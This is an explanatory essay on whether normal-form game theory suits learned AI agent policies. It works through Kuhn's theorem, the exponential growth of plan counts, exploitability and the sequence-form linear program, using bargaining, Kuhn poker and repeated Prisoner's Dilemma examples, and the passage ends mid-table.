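# Can normal-form game theory be used to analyse interacting AI agents? Strategy counts, the sequence form and learned policies

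## What do a game table, a game tree and a learned policy each describe?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends partly on what the others do. Game theorists call the participants players and describe these situations, or games, in two standard ways. The extensive form is a tree that shows who moves when, what each player knows at that moment, and what payoff each player receives at the end. The normal form is a table in which each row or column stands for one player's complete plan for the game, and each cell holds the payoffs that result when the players follow those plans.

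Researchers use game tables and game trees to study AI agents that trade, negotiate or compete. Such an agent is usually a neural network that takes in the history so far and returns probabilities for its next action. Nobody writes out the agent's complete plan, and for most agents it would be impossible to do so. Whether the table is useful for studying these agents depends on how the table, the tree and the network relate to each other, which a very small game can show.

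### A bargaining game as a tree

Two software agents, a seller and a buyer, bargain over one item. Before they start, the seller privately learns its cost, which is 0 or 40, and the buyer privately learns what the item is worth to it, which is 60 or 100. All four combinations are equally likely. The seller then asks for a price of 80 or 50, and the buyer accepts or refuses. If the buyer refuses, there is a second and last round with the same choices. If there is a sale, the seller gets the price minus its cost, and the buyer gets its value minus the price. Each gets 5 less if the sale happens in the second round, as a charge for the delay. If there is no sale, both get nothing.

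The tree begins with the signals. No agent chooses them, so game theorists assign them to chance, or nature, which *Foundations of extensive-form games* (Farina, 2024) calls a fictitious player. Chance picks among its branches with fixed and known probabilities. The tree branches again from each of the four resulting points with the seller's price, then with the buyer's answer, and so on to the endings, where the payoffs are given.

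Because signals are private, an agent often does not know where it is in the tree. A seller with cost 0 cannot tell the point where the buyer's value is 60 from the point where it is 100. Those two points form an information set, a group of points that the player to move cannot tell apart. The seller must choose the same action, or randomise in the same way, at both. If the seller asks 80 and the buyer refuses, the seller reaches a new information set, defined by its cost, the price it asked and the refusal, which again contains two points.

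Neither agent in this game ever loses information, a property called perfect recall. If a player with perfect recall cannot tell two points in the game apart, it made the same moves and observations on the way to each. A seller that forgot its first price would not have perfect recall, because asking 80 and asking 50 would then lead to the same information set.

### Plans and the table

A pure strategy is a plan that fixes one move at each of a player's information sets, including those that play may never reach. The seller has six information sets (for each cost, one in the first round and two in the second) and the buyer has twelve, so the seller has 64 plans and the buyer has 4,096. The full table has one cell for each pair of plans, or 262,144 cells, but four are enough to show how it works. The first number in each cell is the seller's expected payoff, and the second is the buyer's.

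| | Buyer accepts any price below its value | Buyer refuses 80 and accepts 50, always |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller asks 80, then 50** | 42.5, 12.5 | 25, 25 |
| **Seller asks 50, then 50** | 30, 30 | 30, 30 |

The payoffs in the top left cell come from following the two plans down the tree. A buyer with value 100 accepts 80 at once and gains 20. A buyer with value 60 refuses, then accepts 50 in the second round and gains 5 after the charge for delay. The buyer's average gain is 12.5. The seller takes in 80 in the first case and 45 in the second, an average of 62.5. Subtracting its average cost of 20 leaves 42.5. Every cell is an average of this kind over the moves of chance.

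A game table reflects what the players know only through the plans it lists. *Foundations of Extensive Form Games* (Sakos, 2025) shows this with a game of two moves, each with two options. If the second player sees the first player's move, it has four plans, because it can answer each move differently. If it does not see the move, it has only two plans in the same tree.

### One draw over plans, or a draw at every move

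Players can also randomise, in one of two ways. With a mixed strategy, the player draws one complete plan from a probability distribution before play begins and then follows it. With a behaviour strategy, the player has a separate probability distribution over moves for each information set and draws a move whenever it has to act.

Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that, under perfect recall, every mixed strategy has a behaviour strategy that produces the same probability distribution over the game's endings, and vice versa. The textbook *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) adds that this holds whatever strategies the other players use.

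The bargaining game shows why. Suppose the seller draws a plan from a mixed strategy and its cost is 0. Under plans with a total weight of 0.2, the seller asks for 80 and insists on 80 after a refusal. Under plans with a total weight of 0.4, it asks for 80 and then comes down to 50. Under the remaining 0.4, it starts at 50. In the behaviour strategy built from these weights, the first price is 80 with probability 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. At the information set that follows a refused 80, only the plans that started at 80 are still relevant. Their total weight is 0.6, and the plans that insist contribute 0.2 to that total, so the seller should insist with probability 0.2 / 0.6, or one third.

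If the buyer refuses a first price of 80 half the time, a seller with cost 0 asks for 80 twice with probability 0.1 either way: 0.2 × 0.5 under the single draw, and 0.6 × 0.5 × 1/3 under separate draws.

The general rule, which Sakos proves by induction along the player's own moves, is the same division:

probability of a move = (weight of plans that make all the player's earlier moves and this one) / (weight of plans that make all the earlier moves)

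If no plan with positive weight leads to the information set, the denominator is zero and any distribution over the moves there is acceptable. To convert a behaviour strategy into a mixed strategy, we set the weight of each complete plan to the product of the probabilities that the behaviour strategy gives to the plan's moves.

Perfect recall makes the division possible because it guarantees that "the player's earlier moves" is the same list at every point of an information set. A mixed strategy can link the seller's price at cost 0 to its price at cost 40, for instance by putting all its weight on plans that set the same price at both costs. The conversion loses this link because it draws the two prices separately. The loss never affects an outcome, since no single play of the game contains both costs.

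The equivalence between mixed and behaviour strategies can fail without perfect recall. Foo and Schipper (2025) point out in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* that Kuhn proved a stronger result than most textbooks report: if every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy, the game must have perfect recall.

### Best responses, equilibrium and exploitability

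A best response is a strategy that earns a player the highest possible payoff given the other players' strategies. In the top left cell of the table, the seller is playing a best response but the buyer is not. The seller will lower the price to 50 if the buyer refuses 80, so a buyer with value 100 does better to refuse and wait. This raises the buyer's average payoff from 12.5 to 25.

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the others', so no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, Nash (1950) defined this equilibrium for games in table form, where each player has finitely many pure strategies and every combination of them gives each player a payoff. He proved that at least one equilibrium always exists if players may randomise over their pure strategies.

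The bottom right cell is an equilibrium of the full bargaining game. A seller facing a buyer that never pays 80 can do no better than ask for 50 at once, and the buyer has no reason to refuse. In another equilibrium, the seller always asks for 80, a buyer with value 100 accepts any price, and a buyer with value 60 refuses every price. The seller's average is still 30, but the buyer's falls to 10.

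How useful an equilibrium is as advice depends on the payoffs. In a zero-sum game, the players' payoffs add up to zero at every ending, so one player's gain is the other's loss. General-sum games don't have this restriction. Bargaining is general-sum because a failed negotiation leaves both agents worse off than a sale could have.

Nash noted that in a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibria give the players the same expected payoffs. Each player's expected payoff is its minimax value, the most it can guarantee itself against an opponent that responds perfectly, and an equilibrium strategy secures that value against any opponent. None of this holds in the bargaining game. If the seller follows the second equilibrium and always asks for 80, while the buyer follows the first and never pays 80, they never trade and both get nothing, even though each is playing its part of an equilibrium.

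Strategies that come out of training are rarely exact equilibria, so researchers measure how far off they are. Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues (2019), in *OpenSpiel*, a widely used software library for games, take each player's gain from switching to a best response and add these gains up. They call the sum NashConv. For the top left cell it is 0 + 12.5 = 12.5. In a two-player zero-sum game, exploitability is half of this sum:

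exploitability(π) = [u₁(b₁, π₂) + u₂(π₁, b₂)] / 2

Here π₁ and π₂ are the strategies under test, b₁ is a best response to π₂, b₂ is a best response to π₁, and u₁ and u₂ are the players' expected payoffs. The result is zero at a Nash equilibrium and positive otherwise.

Suppose two agents play a zero-sum game in which each chooses channel A or B without seeing the other's choice. The first agent wins 1 from the second if the channels match and loses 1 if they differ. The first agent picks A 60 percent of the time, and the second picks A half the time. The best response to the first agent is always to pick B, which wins 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per round on average. No strategy wins anything on average against the second agent. Exploitability is therefore (0 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.1. *Easy as ABCs* (2024) does not divide by two and would report 0.2, so figures from different papers are not always comparable.

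The formula does not include the minimax value. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) starts from a different definition, which measures how far each strategy's worst-case payoff falls short of the value of the game. It shows that the value cancels when the two shortfalls are added, because one player's value is the negative of the other's. One can therefore grade a strategy without first solving the game, but this needs two best responses, and computing an exact best response requires a pass through the entire tree.

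### A learned policy is a behaviour strategy

In reinforcement learning, where an agent improves by trial and error, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Lanctot and colleagues define it as a function that maps a player's information state (another name for its information set) to a probability distribution over the legal actions. A behaviour strategy is defined the same way, and *Coordination in Adversarial Sequential Team Games via Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explicitly equates the two.

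A trained network can take the seller's place. Its input is everything the seller has seen and done, for example that its cost is 0, it asked 80 and the buyer refused. Its output might be 80 with probability one third and 50 with probability two thirds. The program samples a price, sends it and waits. During play, it never computes what it would have asked at cost 40 or after a different first price. Those answers are implicit in the network's weights, and anyone can obtain them by feeding in the corresponding histories.

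Some evaluations record a trained policy's action probabilities at every information set of the game. *NashDreamer* (2026), which presents a method for training agents in zero-sum games with hidden information, does this in its tests by replaying the history that leads to each information set and recording the probabilities that the network returns. These probabilities form an ordinary behaviour strategy, and the paper calculates exact best responses to it over the full tree. This is practical only when the game is small enough to visit in full.

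Kuhn's theorem connects the network to the table. A network that never randomises is one pure strategy, or one row of the table. A network that randomises corresponds to a mixture of rows, with weights given by the product rule above. Conversely, if a company trains ten sellers and picks one at random before each negotiation, it is using a mixed strategy, and some single policy would produce exactly the same distribution of outcomes.

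All of this assumes that the network receives the full history. Lanctot and colleagues distinguish the information state from an observation, which is a partial view of that state. A seller that reads only the buyer's latest message acts on an observation, so it may be unable to tell apart situations that an agent with perfect recall could.

If agents have full memory, the table describes their learned policies correctly. It also has the right equilibria, because Nash equilibrium is defined only in terms of strategies and expected payoffs, and the table contains both. Sakos concludes that every finite game with perfect recall has an equilibrium in behaviour strategies, since every finite game has one in mixed strategies.

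The table leaves out the order of moves, which matters for judging equilibria. In the bottom right cell, the buyer plans to refuse 80 even in the last round and even when its value is 100, although accepting would then earn it 15 and refusing would earn it nothing. This plan doesn't reduce the buyer's payoff only because the seller's plan never leads to that situation. Savani and von Stengel (2014) work through a similar case in *Game Theory Explorer*, in which the second player sees the first player's move. Reasoning backwards from the end of the tree gives payoffs of 5 and 2. The table also contains a second equilibrium, with payoffs of 4 and 4, which depends on the second player planning a move that would hurt it if it had to make it. Both are Nash equilibria of the game, but the tree is needed to see why the second is suspect.

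The more familiar objection to the table is its size. Farina calls the exponential number of plans the table's "most glaring issue", but says that at least one learning procedure for the table can run exactly, in a reasonable time, without anyone writing the table out. He concludes that people were wrong to believe, as they long did, that the number of plans made computing with the normal form infeasible. If the table's equilibria are those of the game, and a learned policy with full memory is a strategy like any other, is computation the only objection to using the table for AI agents?

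## How fast does the number of complete plans grow?

The size of the table follows from the definition of a plan. A pure strategy fixes one move at each of a player's information sets, and the move at one set places no limit on the move at another. Von Stengel (1999), in *Computing Equilibria for Two-Person Games*, accordingly defines a player's pure strategies as the product of the moves available at all its information sets. To count them, we multiply:

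number of plans = (moves at set 1) × (moves at set 2) × … × (moves at set K)

A player with A moves at each of K information sets has A^K plans. In the bargaining game, the seller has 2^6 = 64 plans and the buyer has 2^12 = 4,096.

If the two agents could bargain for a third round, the seller would have 14 information sets and the buyer 28, so the table would grow from 262,144 cells to about 4.4 trillion. The tree would grow from 77 points to 173. Koller and Pfeffer (1995) explain in *Generating and Solving Imperfect Information Games* that the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of information sets, and larger trees usually have more information sets.

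### Merging plans that never differ in play

Many of these plans differ only in moves that would never be played. A seller's plan to ask 80 first must also include a price for the case where it asked 50 and the buyer refused, although the seller will never be in that position. Two plans that differ only in that price give the same result against every buyer, so their rows in the table are identical. The reduced normal form keeps one row from each group of identical rows.

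We can count the merged plans by looking at the game from one player's side. Farina draws this view as a smaller tree made up of decision points, where the player moves, and observation points, where it learns something. At a decision point we add the counts of the branches, because a plan follows only one of them. At an observation point we multiply them, because a plan must include a response to everything the player might see. A branch with no further decisions counts as 1.

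In one of Farina's examples, the player first chooses between two moves. After the first move, the player sees one of two observations and has two options in each case, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 plans. The second move leads to a single decision with three options, which gives 3 plans. The player therefore has 4 + 3 = 7 merged plans, compared with 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 before merging.

In the two-round bargaining game, the seller chooses between two first prices at each cost and, if the buyer refuses, between two second prices. That gives 2 + 2 = 4 merged plans per cost and 4 × 4 = 16 for the two costs together. For each first price and each value, the buyer can accept, or refuse and plan an answer to each of two second prices, which gives 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 possibilities. With two first prices and two values, the buyer has 5^4 = 625 merged plans. Merging reduces the table from 262,144 cells to 16 × 625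 = 10,000.

### Signals multiply the count

Merging removes only the choices at information sets that a player's own earlier moves rule out. It does not reduce the number of plans when chance or another player decides which information set the player reaches. The player's own earlier moves do not distinguish these sets, which von Stengel calls parallel, so a plan must specify a separate move at each.

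This is why even a shallow game can have an enormous table. Suppose a buyer learns its value for an item, which is one of 100 possible values, and then accepts or refuses a fixed price. The tree has 301 points and the buyer moves only once, but it has 2^100 plans, or about 1.3 × 10^30, and none of them merge. Most are absurd, such as accepting at every even value and refusing at every odd one, but each has its own row.

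Depth alone is much less of a problem. Consider a player that decides up to 100 times in a row whether to stop or continue, and learns nothing along the way. It also has 2^100 plans, but plans that differ only in what they specify after the player stops are equivalent. Merging these leaves 101 plans, one for each step at which the player could stop and one for never stopping.

Most games of interest have many signals. Gatti, Panozzo and Restelli (2013) note in *Efficient evolutionary dynamics with extensive-form games* that the reduced normal form can be much smaller than the full one and still be exponential in the size of the tree. Celli and Gatti (2018) also describe the reduced form as exponential in the number of information sets in *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games*.

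### Kuhn poker

Poker is a common test case because every card a player might hold is a signal. Kuhn (1950) cut the game down in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* until he could compute every optimal strategy. Two players each put in one unit and draw a card from a pack of three, numbered 1 to 3. The first player bets one more unit or passes, and then the second player has the same choice. If both bet or both pass, the higher card wins. If only the first player bets, that player takes the pot. If the first player passes and the second bets, the first player can then match the bet or give up the original unit.

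The first player has two information sets for each card, one at the opening move and one when facing a bet after passing. The second player also has two, one after a pass and one after a bet. With three cards, each player has 6 information sets and 2^6 = 64 plans, so the table has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells. *Kuhn Poker Description*, a worked example for game-solving software, gives the same total and calls the game tractable at that size.

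Merging reduces only the first player's number of plans. If the first player bets, it never moves again, so it has three options for each card: bet, pass and then give up, or pass and then match. That makes 3^3 = 27 plans. The second player moves only once per game, so all 64 of its plans remain.

Kuhn still found the number of plans "unwieldy" and reduced it further by looking at the payoffs. A player holding the 1 gains nothing by matching a bet, and a player holding the 3 gains nothing by giving up. Plans that include such moves are dominated, meaning that some other plan does at least as well whatever the opponent does. After two rounds of removing dominated plans, the first player had 8 left and the second had 4. Unlike merging, which is mechanical and works for any payoffs, these cuts depend on the particular game. Kuhn also needed a separate argument to show that he had not removed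 any optimal strategies.

The numbers soon become unmanageable with a larger pack. For n cards, each player has 2n information sets and 4^n plans. Merging reduces the first player's total to 3^n and leaves the second player's at 4^n. With a full suit of 13 cards, the first player has 67,108,864 plans before merging and 1,594,323 after. The merged table has about 107 trillion cells, although the tree has only 1,405 points. A fourteenth card would add 234 points to the tree and multiply the size of the merged table by 12.

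*What game are we playing?* (2018), which uses this kind of game with n cards, states that the reduced normal form does not improve the exponential explosion. Merging removes no plans for the second player. For the first player, it cuts the number of plans by a factor of about 42 at 13 cards, but the number still triples with every added card. In practice, Koller and Pfeffer converted poker games with growing packs into tables and gave them to a standard solver, but could not obtain any results from the tables for their larger games.

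Adding players makes the table grow even faster, because it needs a cell for every combination of their plans. *Variable Bound Tightening for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) uses a three-player version of Kuhn poker with 16 information sets per player and 601 points in the tree. With two moves at each set, each player has 65,536 plans, so the full table would have about 281 trillion cells. The paper removes dominated moves, as Kuhn did, which reduces the tree to 415 points but keeps all 48 information sets.

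### The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

Repeated play also creates signals, because players see each other's earlier moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose they play T rounds and see both moves after every round.

Each round has four possible results, so there are 4^(t−1) possible histories before round t, and every history is a separate information set. Over all rounds, each player has

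1 + 4 + 16 + … + 4^(T−1) = (4^T − 1) / 3

information sets, and the number of its plans is 2 raised to that power.

The merged count leaves out the player's own past moves, because the plan already fixes them. A merged plan needs only a move for each possible record of the other player's moves, and there are 2^(t−1) such records before round t. These add up to 2^T − 1 over a game of T rounds, so each player has 2^(2^T − 1) merged plans. In a two-round game, a merged plan consists of three choices, namely a first move, a second move if the other player cooperated, and a second move if it defected. This gives 2^3 = 8 merged plans, including tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

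The rule of adding and multiplying gives the same result. If M(T) is the number of merged plans for T rounds, then M(T) = 2 × M(T−1)², because the player picks one of two first moves and then needs a plan for the remaining T−1 rounds after each of the other player's two possible moves. Each extra round therefore squares the previous count and doubles the result.

| Rounds | Points in the tree | Information sets per player | Merged plans per player |
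|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 31 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 127 | 21 | 128 |
| 5 | 2,047 | 341 | 2,147,483,648 |
| 10 | 2,097,151 | 349,525 | about 9 × 10^307 |

Without merging, a player would have far more plans: about 4.5 × 10^102 for five rounds, and a number with 105,218 digits for ten. Even with merging, the count for ten rounds is about half the largest number that the standard double-precision format can hold. The tree for the ten-round game has only about two million points, which an ordinary laptop can store.

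*Growing Strategy Sets in Repeated Games* describes this growth as double-exponential in the number of repetitions. The number of histories grows exponentially, and the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of histories, because each plan assigns a move to every history. If the players could not see each other's moves, a merged plan would be a list of T moves, and ten rounds would give 1,024 plans instead of 9 × 10^307.

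General-purpose solvers reach their limits long before ten rounds. Savani and von Stengel report that methods for finding every equilibrium of a two-player table take prohibitively long once each player has more than 25 or 30 plans, though methods for finding a single equilibrium can still work with several hundred. Three rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma give each player 128 merged plans, already too many for finding every equilibrium. Four rounds give 32,768, far more than the several hundred they report for finding one.

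A trained network that plays ten rounds must define only one probability of cooperating at each of 349,525 information sets. An agent that exchanges free text with its opponent has far more information sets, because every possible message is a signal.

### One player for each information set

The number of plans grows because each plan combines moves across information sets. Another option, the agent form, avoids this by giving each information set its own fictitious player, who chooses only the move made there. Gatti and colleagues explain that all the fictitious players standing in for one original player receive that player's payoff. In this form, Kuhn poker has 12 players with two moves each, for a total of 24 moves instead of 128 plans.

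The payoff table does not get smaller, however. It needs a cell for every combination of moves by the 12 players, which makes 2^12 = 4,096 cells, as many as the 64-by-64 table. The two tables are always the same size, because both sizes are products of the same numbers, grouped differently. Gatti and colleagues call the agent form linear in the size of the tree, which is correct only if the payoffs stay in the tree and are not written out as a table.

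Equilibrium is also a weaker condition in the agent form. Each fictitious player considers only its own move, so an equilibrium rules out gains from changing the move at one information set, but not gains from changing moves at several at once. For example, in a game from von Stengel's chapter, player 1 can stop at once or continue. If player 1 continues, player 2 chooses l or r, and player 1 then chooses S or T without seeing player 2's choice. Player 1's payoffs are as follows.

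| | Player 2 chooses l | Player 2 chooses r |
|---|---|---|
| **Stop** | 3 | 3 |
| **Continue, then S** | 0 | 6 |
| **Continue, then T** | 2 | 5 |

Suppose player 1 stops but has S as its later move, and player 2 would choose l with probability 0.6. If player 1 changes only its first move, it gets 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 6 = 2.4, which is less than the 3 it gets by stopping. If it changes only S to T, it still stops and gets 3. Player 2 never gets to move, so it cannot gain either. These strategies are therefore an equilibrium of the agent form. But if player 1 changes both of its moves, it gets 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.2, which is more than 3, so they are not a Nash equilibrium of the original game. Every Nash equilibrium in behaviour strategies is an equilibrium of the agent form, but the reverse does not hold.

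To rule out such joint changes, we have to let the original player choose all its move probabilities together. The first player in Kuhn poker has only six, but the probability that it passes and then matches a bet is the product of two of them. Koller and Pfeffer point out that the expected payoff is therefore not a linear function of the move probabilities, so linear programming, the standard method for solving zero-sum tables, does not apply to them directly. Giving each complete plan its own probability makes the payoff linear again, which is why the standard algorithms used the normal form despite its size.

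## How does the sequence form avoid the growth?

The normal form keeps payoffs linear by giving every complete plan its own probability. The sequence form also keeps them linear, but with far fewer unknowns, by treating the product of a player's successive move probabilities as a single unknown. A player needs one unknown for each list of its own moves that can occur in the tree, and there are never more such lists than points in the tree.

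### Sequences and their weights

A sequence is the list of a player's own moves on the way to some point in the tree, leaving out moves by chance and the other players. Moves at different information sets count as different moves, so asking 80 at cost 0 and asking 80 at cost 40 belong to different sequences. In the two-round bargaining game, the seller has 13 sequences. One is the empty sequence, which describes the seller before it has moved. The rest are split evenly between the two costs, with six for each. Two of those six contain only a first price, and four contain a first and a second price.

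With perfect recall, exactly one sequence leads to each information set, so the last move is enough to identify a sequence. Von Stengel therefore counts one sequence for every move at every information set, plus the empty one:

number of sequences = 1 + (moves at set 1) + (moves at set 2) + … + (moves at set K)

The formula for complete plans multiplies these same numbers, so the buyer has 4,096 plans but only 25 sequences.

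A realization plan gives each sequence a weight, which is the probability that the player makes all the moves in the sequence, assuming that chance and the other player allow them. Suppose the seller from the Kuhn's theorem example never raises its price after starting at 50. At cost 0, its realization plan is as follows.

| Sequence | Weight |
|---|---|
| Empty | 1 |
| 80 | 0.6 |
| 50 | 0.4 |
| 80, then 80 | 0.2 |
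| 80, then 50 | 0.4 |
| 50, then 80 | 0 |
| 50, then 50 | 0.4 |

The weights have to satisfy three conditions. The empty sequence has weight 1. At each information set, the weights of the sequences that continue from it add up to the weight of the sequence that leads to it. No weight is negative. In symbols, with r for the weights:

r(empty) = 1

r(sequence leading to the set, then move 1) + r(sequence leading to the set, then move 2) + … = r(sequence leading to the set)

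In the table, the weights after a first price of 80 are 0.2 and 0.4, which add up to 0.6. The weights on the seller's two first prices at cost 40 add up to 1, because the empty sequence, which has weight 1, leads to that information set too. The weights in a whole realization plan usually add up to more than 1, so the plan is not a probability distribution over sequences.

Any weights that meet these conditions describe a strategy the player can actually use. To recover the behaviour strategy, we divide:

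probability of a move = r(sequence leading to the set, then the move) / r(sequence leading to the set)

After a refused 80, the seller insists with probability 0.2 / 0.6, or one third, as before. If the seller never started at 50, the division after a refused 50 would be 0 / 0. Any probabilities are then acceptable, as in Kuhn's conversion, and von Stengel suggests making all the moves equally likely. If only the other player's moves prevent play from reaching an information set, the weight leading there is still positive, so the division works.

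Converting a behaviour strategy to a realization plan takes only multiplication. To convert a trained network's policy, a researcher would read off its action probabilities at every information set and multiply them along each sequence.

### Many corners, few sides

This description still includes the complete plans, which are the realization plans in which every weight is 0 or 1. A player's realization plans form a polytope, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a polygon, whose corners are the player's merged plans. There can be exponentially many corners, but the number of equations and inequalities needed to describe the polytope grows only in proportion to the size of the tree.

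The buyer with 100 possible values and a fixed price has 2^100 plans but only 201 sequences. For each value, the weights of accepting and refusing add up to 1, so the buyer chooses 100 separate numbers between 0 and 1. The possible choices form a 100-dimensional cube, which has 2^100 corners but only 200 sides. A linear program can describe the cube by its sides, without listing the corners.

The sequence form is smaller because, like a behaviour strategy, it leaves out links between moves that can never occur in the same play. *Computing normal form perfect equilibria for extensive two-person games* (von Stengel, van den Elzen and Talman, 2002) shows that two mixed strategies have the same realization plan exactly when they reach every point of the tree with the same probabilities, whatever the opponent plays.

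### Payoffs and constraints as matrices

In the stop-or-continue game that showed the weakness of the agent form, player 1 has five sequences and player 2 has three. Player 1's payoff matrix, A, has a row for each of player 1's sequences and a column for each of player 2's.

| | Empty | l | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Empty** | | | |
| **Stop** | 3 | | |
| **Continue** | | | |
| **Continue, then S** | | 0 | 6 |
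| **Continue, then T** | | 2 | 5 |

Only the endings of the game (the leaves of the tree) contribute payoffs. A pair of sequences that does not lead to an ending has a blank cell, which counts as zero. If there are chance moves on the way to an ending, we multiply the payoff by the probability of those moves before entering it in the cell.

Let x be player 1's realization plan and y player 2's, both written as columns of weights. Player 1's expected payoff is xᵀAy: for each cell, multiply the payoff by the two weights, then add everything up. If player 2 chooses l with probability 0.6, this becomes

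3 × x(Stop) + 2.4 × x(Continue, then S) + 3.2 × x(Continue, then T)

The expression contains no products of player 1's unknowns. Player 1 can shift weight from "Stop" to "Continue, then T" and find the improvement from 3 to 3.2 that is missed in the agent form. The equilibria of the sequence form are therefore the Nash equilibria of the original game, not the weaker equilibria of the agent form.

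The constraints also fit in a matrix, called E, with one row for the empty sequence and one for each information set.

| | Empty | Stop | Continue | Continue, then S | Continue, then T | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 1 | | | | | 1 |
| **First move** | −1 | 1 | 1 | | | 0 |
| **Second move** | | | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Player 1's weights x must satisfy Ex = e and x ≥ 0, where e is the column of totals. Player 2's weights y must satisfy Fy = f and y ≥ 0, where F and f are built in the same way.

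### The linear program for zero-sum games

Von Stengel derives the program in three steps. Hold player 2's plan y fixed. Player 1's best response is then the solution of

maximise xᵀ(Ay) subject to Ex = e, x ≥ 0

Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, with one unknown for each constraint of the original. The dual of the best-response program is

minimise eᵀu subject to Eᵀu ≥ Ay

The vector u contains one unknown for the start of the game and one for each of player 1's information sets. Each unknown is an upper limit on what player 1 can still earn from that point, weighted by the probability that chance and player 2 make the moves leading there. The inequality for a move requires the unknown at its information set to be at least the payoff the move earns directly, plus the unknowns at any information sets of player 1 that come next. Because e is a 1 followed by zeros, eᵀu is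 the unknown for the start. Minimising it is equivalent to working backwards through player 1's decisions and taking the best move at each. By the duality theorem of linear programming, the two programs have the same optimal value, so the smallest possible eᵀu is the payoff of a best response to y.

In a zero-sum game, player 2 wants that payoff to be as low as possible. If we used the first program, player 2 would have to minimise a maximum in which x and y multiply each other. The dual has no maximum and no x, so y can simply join u as an unknown:

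minimise eᵀu subject to Fy = f, Eᵀu − Ay ≥ 0, y ≥ 0

This is a linear program whose solution gives an optimal plan for player 2 and the value of the game. Its dual gives an optimal plan for player 1, and standard solvers usually return both. The program for a payoff table has the same form, with E and F each consisting of a single row of ones, because the probabilities in a mixed strategy only have to be non-negative and add up to 1.

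### Solving Kuhn poker

In three-card Kuhn poker, each player has six information sets, which give 13 sequences and 7 equality constraints per player. The payoff matrix has 13 × 13 = 169 cells, of which 30 are nonzero because each of the six possible deals can end in five ways. The linear program has 20 unknowns: 13 weights for the second player and 7 numbers u for the first.

In one solution, the second player always bets after a pass and always matches a bet when it holds the 3. With the 2, it always passes after a pass, and it matches a bet one third of the time. With the 1, it never matches a bet, but it bluffs after a pass one third of the time.

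We can check this plan by computing the numbers u from the end of the game backwards. Suppose the first player holds the 2, has passed and now faces a bet. The second player holds the 1 or the 3, and each of these deals has probability 1/6. The second player bets one third of the time with the 1 and always with the 3, so the two cases have probabilities 1/18 and 3/18.

- Giving up loses 1 in both cases, which contributes −4/18.
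- Matching wins 2 in the first case and loses 2 in the second, which contributes 2/18 − 6/18 = −4/18.

So u at this information set is −4/18. Passing with the 2 also wins 1 when the second player holds the 1 and passes, which adds 2/18 and makes passing worth −2/18. Betting wins 1 against the 1 and loses 2 against the 3, for a total of −3/18. The first player should therefore pass, and u at the opening decision is −2/18. The same calculation for the other cards gives this table.

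| First player's card | Worth of betting | Worth of passing | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6/18 | −6/18 | −6/18 |
| 2 | −3/18 | −2/18 | −2/18 |
| 3 | 7/18 | 7/18 | 7/18 |

The three numbers in the last column add up to −1/18, so no strategy earns the first player more than that against this opponent.

The first player can also guarantee an average of at least −1/18, for example by passing every time, then giving up with the 1, matching with the 3, and matching one third of the time with the 2. Against the second player's best responses, this earns the first player 6/18 from hands where the second player holds the 1, nothing where it holds the 2, and −7/18 where it holds the 3, for a total of −1/18. Since the second player can keep the first player's average from going any higher, −1/18 is the value of the game. The first player loses an average of one eighteenth of a unit per hand, as Kuhn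 found in 1950.

In another optimal plan, the first player always bets with the 3 and bluffs with the 1 one third of the time. With the 2, it passes and then matches a bet two thirds of the time. Any weighted average of the two realization plans is also optimal, because the constraints and the payoffs are linear in the weights.

### Larger games

The difference between adding and multiplying grows quickly with the game.

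| Game | Merged plans per player | Sequences per player |
|---|---|---|
| Two-round bargaining | 16 and 625 | 13 and 25 |
| Kuhn poker, 3 cards | 27 and 64 | 13 |
| Kuhn poker, 13 cards | 1,594,323 and 67,108,864 | 53 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, 5 rounds | 2,147,483,648 | 683 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, 10 rounds | about 9 × 10^307 | 699,051 |

For 13-card Kuhn poker, the linear program has only 80 unknowns. In the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the way a program stores the payoff matrix also matters, because the full matrix would have about 489 billion cells. Only 1,048,576 of them, or about two in a million, correspond to endings, so a program should store only those.

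### How researchers arrived at it

Several researchers found the idea independently. According to von Stengel, I. V. Romanovskii published an equivalent construction in the Soviet Union in 1962 and proved the result for zero-sum games, but English-speaking researchers overlooked it for decades. Reinhard Selten defined the same strategy spaces and payoffs in 1988 to use their linearity in a theoretical argument, not for computation.

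In 1992 Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo published a method that solves two-player zero-sum games in time polynomial in the size of the tree. They used sequences for one player and kept complete plans for the other. Their program therefore had few unknowns but could have exponentially many inequalities, which the algorithm checked only as needed. In 1996 von Stengel used sequences for both players, so the size of the program grew only linearly with the size of the tree. Koller and Pfeffer, whose solver could not handle the tables of their larger poker games, built this program into their software for generating and solving game trees.

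Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel extended the approach to two-player general-sum games, also in 1996. Each player has its own payoff matrix, so a single minimisation no longer works for both. Both best-response conditions must hold at once, and a sequence may have positive weight only if its inequality holds with equality. These conditions form a linear complementarity problem. The problem is still only as large as the tree, but the known algorithms can take exponentially many steps in the worst case.

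### A direct comparison of the two forms

To test how much the smaller description helps in practice, von Stengel, van den Elzen and Talman ran the same algorithm for general-sum games on the sequence form and on the reduced normal form. The algorithm starts at a chosen pair of strategies and follows a path to an equilibrium. In the test games, two players alternate, each move has two options, and a player sees every earlier move except the one its opponent has just made. The payoffs were random whole numbers from 1 to 100. The times below are averages on a 400 MHz Pentium computer.

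| Moves per game | Points in the tree | Merged plans | Sequences | Time, merged table | Time, sequence form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
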